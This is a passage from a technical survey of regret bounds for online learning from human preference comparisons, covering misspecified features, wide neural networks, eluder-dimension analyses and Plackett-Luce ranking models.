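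A smaller experiment in the earlier version is closer to online RLHF. Li and colleagues split a set of prompts into 20 chunks and updated both the reward model and a small policy, Llama-3.2-1B, after each chunk. They used an existing reward model from the Llama 3 family as the oracle. Their selection rule achieved more cumulative reward than choosing responses at random, showing the two best, or pairing the best with the worst. Because the oracle comes from the same model family as the learner, it probably rewards qualities that the learner's features already encode, which makes this an easier test for fixed features.

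### A small error that never goes away

The effect of misspecification is easiest to derive when the learner observes rewards directly, as numbers. Observation i is then φ_i·θ* + e_i plus noise, and least squares estimates the weights as V⁻¹ Σ φ_i y_i. The errors shift the predicted reward of a response with features φ by

Σ (φᵀ V⁻¹ φ_i) e_i ≤ u(φ) √(Σ e_i²),

where the inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. Misspecification therefore adds √(Σ e_i²) to the radius β of the confidence set. If every error is as large as ε, this is ε√T. Noise alone contributes a radius of about √d, which grows only logarithmically. Multiplying both by the total uncertainty of √(dT) gives, up to logarithms,

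regret ≤ d√T + ε√d T.

The second term is linear in T, so the average regret per round stops falling at about ε√d, however much data is collected.

Some linear regret is unavoidable for any learner that distinguishes responses only by φ. Suppose that for every prompt two responses have identical frozen features but one is better by 0.1. Any comparison between them has z = 0, so its label cannot change the weights. A learner that picks between them at random loses 0.05 per round on average, or 500 after 10,000 rounds. In *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees*, Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues (2022) warn that a learner may suffer linear regret if it settles on a misspecified feature map.

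The factor √d is a worst case. Suppose there are four features, and the learner has measured four responses, one along each axis, whose true rewards all lie ε above the best linear fit. Each estimated weight is then ε too high. A new response with features (½, ½, ½, ½) also has length 1, but its estimate is too high by 4 × ½ × ε = 2ε. With 4,096 features the same construction gives 64ε, so an error of 0.1 becomes 6.4. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the new estimate is typically off by about ε. This is less reassuring for a trained policy than for a response drawn at random, because training searches for responses with high estimated reward, and the more candidates it considers, the more likely it is to find one for which the errors add up.

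A learner that ignores ε can also become confident in a wrong ranking. After 10,000 comparisons along one direction, the uncertainty there is about 0.01. With β = 1, the margin of error is also about 0.01, a tenth of the error if ε = 0.1, so the learner may drop the best response and never show it again. Adding ε√T to the radius widens the margin by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is just enough to prevent this. But the learner needs to know ε to do so, and it cannot learn from comparisons how large e is on responses that no labeller has seen.

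The best argument for keeping the features fixed is that, by the same calculation, having too few labels hurts the learner more than slightly wrong features do until it has a great many comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so to first order the errors add at most ½√(Σ e_i²) to the radius that Li and colleagues measure with H. With 6,400 comparisons and ε = 0.1, this is 4, compared with about 64 from noise. The two become equal at 4d/ε², or about 1.6 million comparisons. An error of 0.1 changes a 50% preference probability to 52.5%, and a good pretrained model may be about that accurate on ordinary questions.

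With ε = 1, however, the crossover comes at about 16,000 comparisons, well within practical budgets. Errors of that size can matter even when they are rare. If 1% of comparisons have an error of 1 and the rest have none, Σ e_i² is the same as when every comparison has an error of 0.1. The rare errors can affect the policy much more than they affect the estimated weights, since the policy may move towards the responses in that 1%. At η = 5, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds by 148, compared with 1.65 for an error of 0.1.

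### Refreshing the features in stages

A developer who expects ε to be large can retrain φ occasionally and freeze it in between, restarting the learner each time. The previous section worked out the cost for evenly spaced restarts. For M stretches of any lengths T_1 to T_M, the regret is of order

d√κ (√T_1 + … + √T_M) ≤ d√(κMT),

again by Cauchy-Schwarz. Equality holds when the stretches have equal length, so the even schedule is the most expensive one. If the last stretch covers half the rounds, the one before it a quarter, and so on, the sum of the square roots never exceeds 2.42√T, however many refreshes there are. Twenty even stretches cost a factor of 4.5. Long late stretches suit features that settle down as training proceeds. If the policy keeps producing new kinds of response at a steady rate, the features may need refreshing at a steady rate too, and the factor √M returns. Where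 a frozen map does not satisfy realizability, its stretch adds a linear term of its own.

Restarts are especially inefficient when d is large. With 4,096-dimensional features, a stretch needs at least 4,096 comparisons to cover every direction once. Splitting 30,000 comparisons into 20 equal stretches leaves 1,500 in each, so the learner would start each stretch with no data and finish it with most directions unmeasured.

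The bounds also give a rough rule for when to refresh the features. Suppose R rounds remain and new features would reduce the error by Δ. The smaller error lowers the bound by an amount on the order of ½Δ√(κd) R, while starting again adds about d√(κR). The refresh improves the bound only if R exceeds 4d/Δ², which for d = 4,000 is 1.6 million rounds at Δ = 0.1 and 16,000 at Δ = 1. Since both terms are upper bounds, this is more a guide to the analysis than a rule for training, but it does suggest that small improvements in the features rarely justify throwing data away.

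The alternative is to keep every prompt and response and re-encode them all after each refresh, which keeps the old labels usable but gives up one-pass learning. With 20 evenly spaced refreshes over 30,000 comparisons, the network would re-encode 315,000 comparisons. With refreshes after half the comparisons, a quarter, an eighth and so on, it would re-encode fewer than 30,000. Re-encoding also brings back the problem of training the features on the same labels that are used to estimate θ. A learner can avoid this by using some comparisons only to train the features and the rest only to fit the last layer, but it then has fewer labels for each.

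### Learning shared features from many tasks

Retraining the features costs labels, so there has to be something to gain from it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Representation Learning in Linear Bandits*, calculated the gain in a simple setting. A learner plays n linear bandits at once, each for T rounds. The rewards in each task depend on d raw features, but only through k combinations of them that all tasks share, with k much smaller than d. The learner does not know the combinations in advance. Yang and colleagues prove a regret of

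n√(kT) + √(dknT),

up to logarithms, and show that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The first term is what the learner would pay if it knew the k combinations, and the second is the price of finding them. Learning each task separately costs n√(dT).

With d = 4,096, k = 16 and 256 tasks, the bound per task is 20√T, compared with 64√T when each task is learned separately. The gain comes entirely from pooling the tasks, and requires the number of tasks to be at least on the order of k. A reward function shared by everyone is a single task, so this result gives no reason to learn features from its labels. The result would support learning features if the labels covered many related rewards, such as those of different groups of users, or if the features came from pretraining on other tasks.

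Their algorithm restarts at the end of every epoch, re-estimating the shared combinations and each task's weights from only that epoch's data. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The epochs grow so quickly that there are only four in 65,536 rounds, ending at rounds 256, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. But the guarantee requires Gaussian features with variation of similar size in every direction, and at least d² rounds per task, which is about 17 million when d is 4,096. It also assumes a linear feature extractor, while a neural network's layers are not linear.

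### Choosing among feature maps

A less ambitious approach is to fix a list of candidate feature maps in advance, such as the last layers of several pretrained models, and let the learner choose between them as labels arrive. This is routine in supervised learning, where one held-out dataset can be used to score every candidate. It is harder online because the learner's data depends on its own choices. A map that would have led to better responses may look no better than the others on the responses the learner showed. Testing that map properly means using it to choose responses for a while and accepting the resulting regret.

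One family of methods treats each candidate as a separate bandit algorithm and runs a master algorithm that learns which to follow. In their 2022 review of this literature, Tirinzoni and colleagues note that the regret of these methods grows polynomially with the number of candidates and that their guarantees cover only worst-case regret. They call it an open question whether either limit can be improved in general.

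Their own algorithm, BanditSRL, uses the linear structure of rewards to do better. The learner uses one feature map at a time and considers switching at rounds spaced by a constant factor γ, which for γ = 2 means about 15 times in 30,000 rounds. Each time, it rules out maps whose mean squared error on all past data is too far above the lowest, then picks the remaining map whose feature vectors for past choices are most evenly spread. Between updates, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward if its lead is large enough relative to the uncertainty, and otherwise leaves the choice to an ordinary bandit algorithm. That algorithm can start afresh after each update or, if it is able to, reuse all the stored data with the new features. To account for reusing labels, the learner divides the allowed error probability for each map by the number of candidate maps.

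The preference for evenly spread features comes from an earlier result by Papini and colleagues. If the features of the best actions, taken over all contexts, span the whole space, then a learner that has found the best actions keeps learning about every direction without adding regret. Its uncertainty eventually falls below the smallest gap between the best action and the next best, and it stops making mistakes, so total regret stays bounded however long it plays. With two features, the best actions span the space if their features are sometimes (1, 0) and sometimes (0, 1), but not if they are always (1, 0). BanditSRL achieves constant regret whenever the list contains a realizable map with this spanning property.

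BanditSRL relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that at least one candidate map is exactly realizable, so the method does not tolerate a list in which every map is slightly wrong. The second is that every wrong map has some minimum average error whichever actions the learner takes. This removes the main difficulty of online selection, because the learner can detect a wrong map whatever data it collects. A language model's features could easily violate the second assumption. Suppose a map cannot distinguish a real citation from an invented one. As long as the current policy never invents citations, the map fits every comparison as well as a correct one would, and its error appears only after training has moved the policy towards invented citations.

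The threshold for ruling out maps is also too loose to use at practical scales. Its largest part is (40/t) d log(12LBt), where L and B bound the lengths of the features and weights. With L = B = 1, d = 4,096 and t = 30,000, this part is about 70, although the squared error in this setting cannot exceed 4. The threshold would not fall below 1 until about 2.8 million rounds, and until then the learner could hardly reject anything. A thousand candidate maps add less than 0.02 to the threshold at 30,000 rounds, so the number of candidates matters little.

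Yang and colleagues and Tirinzoni and colleagues both assume numerical rewards, but parts of their work should carry over to comparisons. If the features of both responses pass through the same linear extractor, so does their difference, and logistic regression can replace least squares with the loss of some factor of κ. The constant-regret argument, however, relies on good actions being informative. A comparison round has zero regret only if both responses are the best ones. When the best response is unique, this means comparing it with itself, which gives z = 0 and no information. The learner therefore has to show a worse response to get information, so constant regret would need a different proof, if it is possible at all.

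Tirinzoni and colleagues also apply their method to neural networks, where the candidates are the infinite set of maps that the network can represent. They replace the hard threshold with a single training loss, the prediction error plus a penalty for poorly spread features, and retrain on stored data at each update. This improved results on several standard bandit benchmarks. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, because the threshold and the error probabilities both require a finite number of candidates.

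## Replace fixed features with a trained network or a class of reward functions

Tirinzoni and colleagues have no guarantee for the neural version of their method, but other researchers have proved guarantees for learners that train the whole reward model. Some make the network so wide that training barely changes its features and the linear proof still applies. Others use a proof without feature vectors, treating the reward model as one function from a large class.

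### Training a very wide network

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the linear reward with a fully connected network. After each comparison, the learner refits all the weights θ to the entire history by minimising the Bradley-Terry log-loss plus a penalty on the distance from the initial weights θ₀. It then chooses the two responses by the rule that Li and colleagues use in deployment.

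To compute the uncertainty, the learner needs a feature vector for each response. Verma and colleagues use the gradient g(a) of the network's output with respect to every weight, taken at θ₀. Each entry of g(a) records how fast the predicted reward of response a would change if one weight moved. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀, the prediction is approximately

h(a; θ) ≈ g(a)·(θ − θ₀),

since Verma and colleagues choose an initialisation that makes the network output zero for every response. This is a linear reward with the fixed feature map g and the weights θ − θ₀. The learner trains every layer, but the features in the proof never move.

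The matrix V has the same form as before. For a network of width m, each comparison contributes z zᵀ/m, where z is now the difference of the two gradients. With u(a, b) as the uncertainty of a pair under this V, the confidence bound holds for every round and every pair of available responses, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|true difference − predicted difference| ≤ (κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λκ) + 1) u(a, b) + 2ε_t.

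B measures how far the weights have to move to reproduce the true reward, and ε_t is the error of the linear approximation at round t. The effective dimension d̃ takes the place of d:

d̃ = log det(I + M/(λκ)),

where M adds up z zᵀ/m over every pair of responses that the learner could have shown in any of the T rounds. With d ordinary features, this logarithm would grow like d log T. The regret is at most of order

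(κ√d̃ + B√(λκ)) √(d̃T),

or κd̃√T if B is small. This is Saha's bound with d̃ in place of d, and it guarantees something only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T.

This approach is attractive because it hardly needs realizability. For any bounded reward function, a wide enough network has some weights near θ₀ that reproduce the reward exactly on every response that comes up, so nobody has to guess the right features. The difficulty is instead in B and d̃, which are large when the reward varies in ways that the initial gradients don't capture well.

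However, one of the standard assumptions makes it hard for d̃ to be small. The analysis assumes that the matrix of similarities between all responses in the T rounds has a smallest eigenvalue of at least some λ₀ > 0. With two responses per round, a short calculation from the definitions shows that d̃ is then at least about T log(1 + 2λ₀/(λκ)). If λ₀ stays constant, d̃ is proportional to T and the regret bound is useless. To keep d̃ below √T, λ₀ has to fall faster than 1/√T, so later responses have to look more and more like combinations of earlier ones. That may well be true of prompts from ordinary users, but it has to be assumed about the data, because using a network does not guarantee it.

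### How wide the network has to be

Ignoring logarithms and the network's depth, the approximation error at round t is of order m^(−1/6) t^(4/3). Verma and colleagues want this to be at most 1/T in the last round, so that the errors add up to a constant. This requires

m^(1/6) ≥ T^(4/3) × T = T^(7/3), or m ≥ T¹⁴.

They list a condition of this form among their requirements. A hundred comparisons would need a width of 10²⁸, and the 6,400 that Li and colleagues used would need about 2 × 10⁵³. A width of 4,096 is enough for fewer than two comparisons. Allowing an error of 1/√T would reduce the exponent to 11 and still give regret of order √T, but the proof of the confidence bound uses another condition that also requires a width of T¹⁴.

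These widths are sufficient but may be far from necessary, and real networks may behave almost linearly at much smaller widths. A sharper proof could lower the exponent, but the main limitation would remain, which is that the method works only because the weights barely move. In the proof, the trained weights stay within 2√(t/(mλ)) of θ₀, and the relative change in the gradients shrinks like m^(−1/6). The theory therefore doesn't cover features that move far during training, the case Li and colleagues left open. For instance, if the initial gradients don't separate real citations from invented ones, a network in this regime can still memorise the labels it has seen, but it can't learn a citation detector that makes the next label easier to predict.

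The theorem also assumes a random initialisation. A developer could instead take gradients at the weights of a pretrained model and treat fine-tuning as a small change to those weights, which is closer to practice. This would need a new proof that some nearby weights reproduce the reward, and the full matrix V for eight billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

The experiments in Verma and colleagues' paper test a different algorithm from the one their theorem covers. They use two hidden layers of width 50, retrain every 20 rounds, and recompute the gradients of all past responses at the current weights, so the features change during learning. On two synthetic rewards, 10(x·θ)² and cos(3x·θ), with five inputs and five responses per round, this learner had lower regret than linear baselines. Recomputing the features of old comparisons can therefore work well on small problems, but the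 theorem covers neither the width nor the changing features. It also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, while the quadratic reward averages about 5.6 on the inputs they used.

### Keeping every function that fits

To analyse features that move far, the proof has to stop relying on feature vectors. Let F be the class of all the reward functions that a reward model could represent, such as one function for every setting of a network's weights. The learner keeps each function in F that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one. For comparisons, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, measure the fit by the Bradley-Terry log-loss. If f̂ has the lowest total loss so far, the confidence set is

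F_t = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f̂) + c}.

A function whose loss exceeds the minimum by c makes the observed labels e^(−c) times as probable as f̂ does. With rewards between −S and S, Ben Yahmed and colleagues set

c = 5/2 + 60(2S + 1) log(N(e + log(1 + t))/δ),

where N is the number of functions in the class or, for an infinite class, the number of grid points needed to cover it to within 1/T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward function is then in the confidence set at every round.

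This threshold is very loose. With 1,000 candidate functions, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, c is about 2,200 after several thousand comparisons. A function that rates every response equally has a loss of 0.693 per comparison, and with rewards in this range the true function's average loss is at least 0.365. The learner therefore needs about 6,800 comparisons to rule out the function that rates every response equally, even if the two responses' rewards always differ as much as the range allows. The constants come from the proof, and a practical version would use a much smaller threshold.

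The uncertainty of a pair is the amount by which the surviving functions disagree about it:

ω(a, b) = the largest value of f(a) − f(b) over F_t, minus the smallest.

For a linear reward this is twice the margin of error in Saha's algorithm.

### The eluder dimension

A general class of reward functions has no matrix whose determinant could grow, so the elliptical potential lemma can't bound the total uncertainty. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension as a replacement in 2013.

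For a scale ε > 0, a query is ε-independent of the earlier queries if two functions in the class differ by more than ε on it, even though their squared differences on the earlier queries sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which each query is ε′-independent of those before it, for a single ε′ ≥ ε. It measures how often a learner that has fitted all past data can still badly mispredict a new query.

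For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is about d. Queries along d different axes are independent, but once two linear functions nearly agree along every axis, they can't differ much anywhere. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) proves upper bounds of d for linear functions and d² for quadratic ones, up to logarithmic factors. If the set of possible queries is finite, the dimension can't exceed the number of queries.

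The regret bound comes from sorting queries into bins. Suppose every function in the confidence set has a total squared error of at most C on the past queries. Look only at the rounds where some surviving function was wrong by more than ε about the pair on show. Put each of these queries in a bin whose contents it is independent of. No bin can hold more queries than the eluder dimension. Once a query depends on the contents of every bin, a function that is wrong by more than ε on it must have accumulated more than ε² of squared error in each bin. The total can't exceed C, so there are fewer than C/ε² such bins. The number of rounds with an error above ε is therefore at most

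(C/ε² + 1) × eluder dimension.

With C = 10, ε = 0.5 and an eluder dimension of 20, the bound is 820 rounds, however long the learner runs. Applying the bound for every ε shows that the uncertainties sum to about √(C × eluder dimension × T).

The argument still holds when the features change during training. Updating a network's inner layers only moves the learner from one function in F to another, and F was fixed before the first comparison. The learner evaluates each candidate function on the original prompts and responses, so it has no outdated feature vectors to correct. It can also train on past labels because the confidence set holds for all functions in F at once, though this makes the set wider, as in the coin-flip example.

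### Choosing both responses together

GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, shows the pair (a, b) that maximises

f̂(a) + f̂(b) + ω(a, b).

Earlier methods chose one response and then a partner for it, or first built a set of promising responses. In the two-dimensional example used for Saha's algorithm, A had an estimated reward of 1, C had 0.8 and B had 0. The pair A and C scores 3.0, which is the sum of their estimated rewards, 1.8, plus an uncertainty of 1.2. Showing A twice scores 2, because a response compared with itself has no uncertainty, so the learner picks A and C. If the estimates stayed the same, the learner would switch to showing A twice after about 98 comparisons, when the uncertainty fell below 0.2.

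The regret of a round is at most ω(a, b), and the proof is short. Let a* be the best response. Because the learner preferred (a, b) to (a*, b) and to (a, a*),

f̂(a*) − f̂(a) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(a*, b), and

f̂(a*) − f̂(b) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(a*, a).

The true lead of a* over a exceeds the estimated lead by at most ω(a*, a), and its true lead over b exceeds the estimate by at most ω(a*, b). In the sum, the uncertainties that involve a* cancel, so the two true leads total at most 2ω(a, b) and average at most ω(a, b).

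### Removing κ from the leading term

A learner with low regret soon shows mostly pairs whose two members are similar in quality, where the slope of the logistic curve is close to its maximum of 1/4. Li and colleagues still convert from H to V at the worst-case rate in every round, which adds a factor of √κ to their bound.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid the conversion by building the slope into the eluder dimension. In their version, a query counts as a surprise if some function has a small excess log-loss on the earlier queries and yet

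(slope at the true reward difference) × (error on the new query)² > ε².

If two responses are equally good, the slope of the logistic function is 0.25, so an error of 0.4 gives 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04. If one response's reward is higher by 10, the slope is about 1/22,000, and the error would have to be about 30 to give the same value. Large errors on pairs where one response is much better therefore don't inflate the dimension.

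This bounds the sum of √s_t ω_t, where s_t is the slope for the pair shown in round t and ω_t is its uncertainty. To get from there to the regret, the proof uses the fact that the slope can't fall far without the learner paying for it. If ρ_t is the regret of round t, then

1/4 ≤ s_t + ρ_t/2.

For example, if the learner shows the best response next to one that is worse by 1, the regret is 0.5 and the slope falls only from 0.250 to 0.197. Splitting each ω_t accordingly gives a term without κ, plus a term of order √(κ × regret). Solving the resulting inequality for the regret yields

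√(T × log N × d_σ) + κ × log N × d_σ²,

up to logarithms, where d_σ is the slope-weighted eluder dimension. For linear rewards, log N and d_σ are both about d, and the bound becomes d√T + κd³. Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that d√T matches a known lower bound. They conclude that learning from preferences is as efficient, statistically, as observing rewards directly.

| Learner | Reward model | Regret, up to logarithms |
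|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear, fixed features, one pass | d√(κT) |
| Verma and colleagues | very wide network | κd̃√T, if B is small |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | linear, full refit | d√T + κd³ |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | any bounded class, full refit | √(T log N d_σ) + κ d_σ² log N |

So the √κ in Li and colleagues' leading term isn't inherent in learning from comparisons. Both papers measure the average regret of the two responses, but their settings differ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a fixed set of responses with no prompts, and they refit to the whole history. The lack of prompts is probably not essential, because the argument compares the chosen pair only with the best response available in the same round, and it seems to work just as well if the responses change from round to round. It is less clear whether a one-pass learner can also remove √κ, because its matrix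 uses slopes at old estimates, which may have been far from the truth.

For realistic sizes, however, the new bound is worse. With d = 4,096 and κ = 22,000, κd³ is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, so d√T + κd³ is smaller than d√(κT) only when T exceeds about κd⁴, or 6 × 10¹⁸ comparisons. The κd³ term is "lower-order" because it does not grow with T, apart from logarithms, but it can still be large at practical values of T.

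The experiments also stop long before the bounds cross. In the linear experiment with 10 features, rewards lie within ±2, so κ is at most 57 and the bounds cross at about 570,000 rounds. The experiment ran for 2,000 rounds with 30 responses, averaged over 20 trials. GINOP had lower regret than three linear baselines, including Saha's algorithm. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute this to the κ in the baselines' exploration bonuses, which is plausible because an inflated bonus makes an algorithm explore for longer. GINOP also beat the neural algorithms of Verma and colleagues on a cosine reward, but the description of that experiment doesn't specify the class of functions that GINOP searched. If it was a class of cosines, the form of the reward function was built into GINOP from the start.

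Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary eluder dimension could have given the same result. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension: localise it!*, prove that the ordinary dimension, computed over a whole class of generalised linear models, can grow exponentially with the range of scores. In their lower bound the exponential factor is at most exp(S/16), where S bounds the scores. Rewards within ±5 give differences of up to 10, so the factor is at most 1.9, and the theorem is much less informative for ordinary ranges than for extremely wide ones. They instead compute the dimension only over functions close to the truth and separately count the rounds in which the estimate is not yet close. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that this count must consider every possible response, whereas the proof bounds it only for the responses the learner showed. If they are right,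 the uncounted rounds could grow in proportion to T.

### What a general class costs

The theory still assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is one of the functions in F, but this assumption is weaker when F is the class of functions an entire network can represent than when it contains only linear functions of frozen features. But a larger class has a larger log N. For a network with eight billion weights, log N is at least of the order of eight billion if each weight needs its own grid. Even if the eluder dimension were 1 and the κ term vanished, the bound would exceed the largest possible regret for rewards within ±5 until about 80 million comparisons had been collected. Real reward models learn from far fewer, presumably because of pretraining, which this count ignores.

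Then there is the eluder dimension itself, which can be enormous for neural networks. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) considers a single ReLU neuron, which outputs max(w·x + b, 0) for an input x with d entries. If R limits the size of the neuron's parameters, the eluder dimension is at least

(R/4ε)^(d/2).

When R/4ε is 10, this number is 100,000 for ten inputs and has more than 2,000 digits for 4,096 inputs. The proof sets the offset b so that the neuron outputs zero except on inputs in one narrow range of directions. There are exponentially many such ranges, and no matter how many the learner has tested and found to be zero, any untested one could still be the one with a nonzero reward. Comparisons don't help, because the learner can pair each direction with a response whose reward is zero under every candidate.

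A problem can have an exponential eluder dimension without being hard. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the dimension is exponential whether the neuron adds to the reward or subtracts from it, and that a different algorithm can do better. If one narrow kind of response is worse than all the others, the learner could in theory mispredict exponentially many times, but it would almost never encounter the bad response and would lose very little. The problem is hard when one narrow kind of response is much better than the rest, because every comparison between ordinary responses is 50-50 and any learner has to try a large share of the directions before it finds the better kind. For a language model that starts from a sensible reference policy, it seems unlikely that human preferences reward anything so isolated. Some analyses of greedy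 sampling for penalised objectives avoid the eluder dimension altogether.

Computation is the most immediate obstacle. To find ω(a, b), the learner has to find the largest and smallest values of f(a) − f(b) among all functions that fit the data well enough, which takes two constrained training runs for every pair. Eight candidate responses make 28 pairs, so the learner needs 56 runs before it can request a single label. If training f̂ stops short of the lowest possible loss, the threshold for fitting well enough rises by the same amount, so the set of functions grows and still contains the true one. Underestimating ω is more serious, because the bound on each round's regret depends on it. For linear and kernel rewards, GINOP's uncertainty has a closed form, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues say it needs about as much computation as existing methods. They leave efficient algorithms for general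 classes to future work.

The learner also has to keep every comparison and refit to all of them after each label. With 30,000 comparisons, even a single pass through the data per refit would require about 450 million comparison evaluations in total. Current proofs allow the learner to discard old data only when the features are fixed.

### Kernels and whole trajectories

Kernel methods lie between fixed features and a general class. A kernel measures the similarity of two responses, and the reward can be any function that is smooth with respect to that similarity. This is equivalent to a linear reward with infinitely many fixed features. The wide network of Verma and colleagues is essentially a kernel method whose similarities come from the network's initial gradients. Kernel bounds replace d with the information gain γ_T, which measures how much T queries can reveal. GINOP's regret bound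 is γ_T√T + κγ_T³. With the Matérn kernel, a common choice, γ_T grows like a power of T, and the regret bound grows like T raised to a power between ½ and ¾ under the smoothness that Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume. In their kernel experiment, a 2025 method that works in phases did about as well as GINOP, and its bound also avoids κ in the leading term.

Other work extends general function classes to preferences between trajectories, where a learner takes H actions and a person compares two complete sequences. The extension matters when the outcome of each step is uncertain, as when a model calls external tools or talks with a user. A single written answer doesn't need it, because the whole answer can count as one action.

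In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) give a learner that draws a value function, which predicts the total future reward of an action, at random in proportion to how well it explains past comparisons. The learner then acts as if that function were correct. They prove that regret, averaged over a prior, is of order √T, with a factor for the Bellman eluder dimension, which applies the same idea to errors in predicting one step from the next. Besides realizability, they need completeness, which means that for any function in the class, the values it implies one step earlier must also form a function in the class. Adding functions to a class can break this condition, so a bigger network isn't always safer. Feng and Fu also give κ as 2 for the logistic link, which can't be right under their own definition because the slope never exceeds 1/4,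 so κ is at least 4. With ten steps worth up to 1 each, κ is about 22,000.

Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, also prove √T regret for trajectory preferences and general classes. (PbRL is preference-based reinforcement learning.) Their measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, accounts for both the length of a trajectory and the fact that labels come from pairs. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d features, it is of order dH, and the regret is at most

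dH√T × max(H^(3/2), 1/κ),

where κ is their own problem-dependent constant. Unlike GINOP's bound, this one keeps the constant in its leading term, although the two bounds cover different problems.

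## Keep a reward but change the rule that turns it into choices

A learner can also keep the reward and replace the Bradley-Terry rule. The smallest such change lets the labeller rank several responses instead of comparing two. In the Plackett-Luce model, the labeller picks the best response from the list with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks the best of the rest by the same rule, and so on. For three responses,

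P(a, then b, then c) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b) + exp(r_c)) × exp(r_b) / (exp(r_b) + exp(r_c)).

If three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the labeller ranks them in that order with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and in the reverse order with probability 0.024. With two responses, the formula is Bradley-Terry.

### What a ranking adds to the proof

Most of the standard proof carries over. The log-loss of one pick is

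log(1 + Σ exp(−z_j·θ)),

where z_j is the feature difference between the chosen response and the j-th one left behind. This is still convex, and still depends on the features only through differences. Its curvature is the sum, over all pairs on the list, of p_j p_k z_jk z_jkᵀ, where p_j is the probability of picking response j. A ranking therefore adds several matrices to V where a comparison adds one, and the potential lemma still holds because the determinant grows at least as fast.

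The curvature also measures how much information longer lists add. If all the responses are equally good and all the feature differences have the same length, a comparison of two responses has a total weight of 0.25. Picking one winner from K responses has a weight of (K − 1)/(2K), which never exceeds 0.5, the weight of two comparisons. This fits Saha's finding that picking winners from longer lists speeds up learning only by constant and logarithmic factors. A full ranking has a larger weight: 0.58 for three responses and 2.20 for seven, or nearly nine comparisons. The labeller reads seven responses instead of about eighteen, but sorting them takes up to 13 pairwise judgements, so the saving is in reading.

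Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse two ways of fitting a linear reward to previously collected rankings of K responses. One maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of each full ranking. The other splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits Bradley-Terry to them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both estimates converge to the true weights. The error bound for the full-ranking fit has a factor of K² that the bound for split pairs lacks, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis and show that the full-ranking fit is more accurate with enough data.

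When the responses are equally good, the split fit needs only 4% more rankings than the full fit to reach the same variance with three responses, and 12% more with seven. The larger danger for an online learner is treating dependent pairs from one ranking as independent. This understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3, so with seven responses the error margins are 1.6 times too narrow and the confidence set may exclude the true weights.

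There are fewer regret bounds for online learning from rankings. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) proves an average regret of order √(log T/(nL)) for a problem with n items and L labels on each compared pair. This bound falls as n grows because more items mean more pairs to label. In terms of the total number of labels T, it is of order √(n/T) up to logarithms, so for a fixed T it grows with n.

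Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that rankings of K items can reduce the number of queries by a factor of up to K. Their method fills the list with copies of two responses, A and B. Under Plackett-Luce, comparisons of disjoint pairs within one ranking are independent, so a list with three copies of each response gives three independent comparisons of A with B. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would work with people. Someone who prefers A will rank all three copies of A above the copies of B, so the three comparisons give no more information than one.

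### What Plackett-Luce leaves in place

Plackett-Luce mishandles near-copies because it sets the odds of choosing A over B to exp(r_A − r_B) whatever else is on the list. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the list also contains A′, which is A with one comma moved. Under the model, adding A′ lowers B's chance of winning from one half to one third. A person who treats A and A′ as the same answer would still pick B half the time, and A and A′ a quarter of the time each. A Plackett-Luce fit to those choices puts B ahead of A by log 2, or 0.69, and at η = 5 this multiplies the odds of B over A by 32. Language models often produce near-copies when they answer the same prompt several times, so such lists would be common.

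Plackett-Luce also assumes a single reward that is the same for everyone and doesn't change over time. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the reward change. Each round has its own rewards, which an adversary may choose, and the labeller ranks the options by Plackett-Luce. If the rankings follow the current round's rewards, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For example, if A is better than B by 2 in 35% of rounds and worse by 1 in the rest, A is better on average by 0.05 but wins only 48.3% of comparisons, the same as if it were always worse by 0.07. Annotators who disagree with each other create the same ambiguity.

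Liu and colleagues recover slow-growing regret when the total change in rewards grows more slowly than T. They don't need this limit if the labeller instead ranks all the options by their average reward so far and the labels are noisy enough. The guarantee fails again when there is almost no noise, because a noiseless ranking shows only the order of the rewards, not their size.

### Other known links

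*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives Bradley-Terry from a model of how annotators choose. Each response has one true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, the choice probability is the logistic function of the reward difference, as in Bradley-Terry. If the bias difference is Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which replaces the logistic function with Φ, the Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

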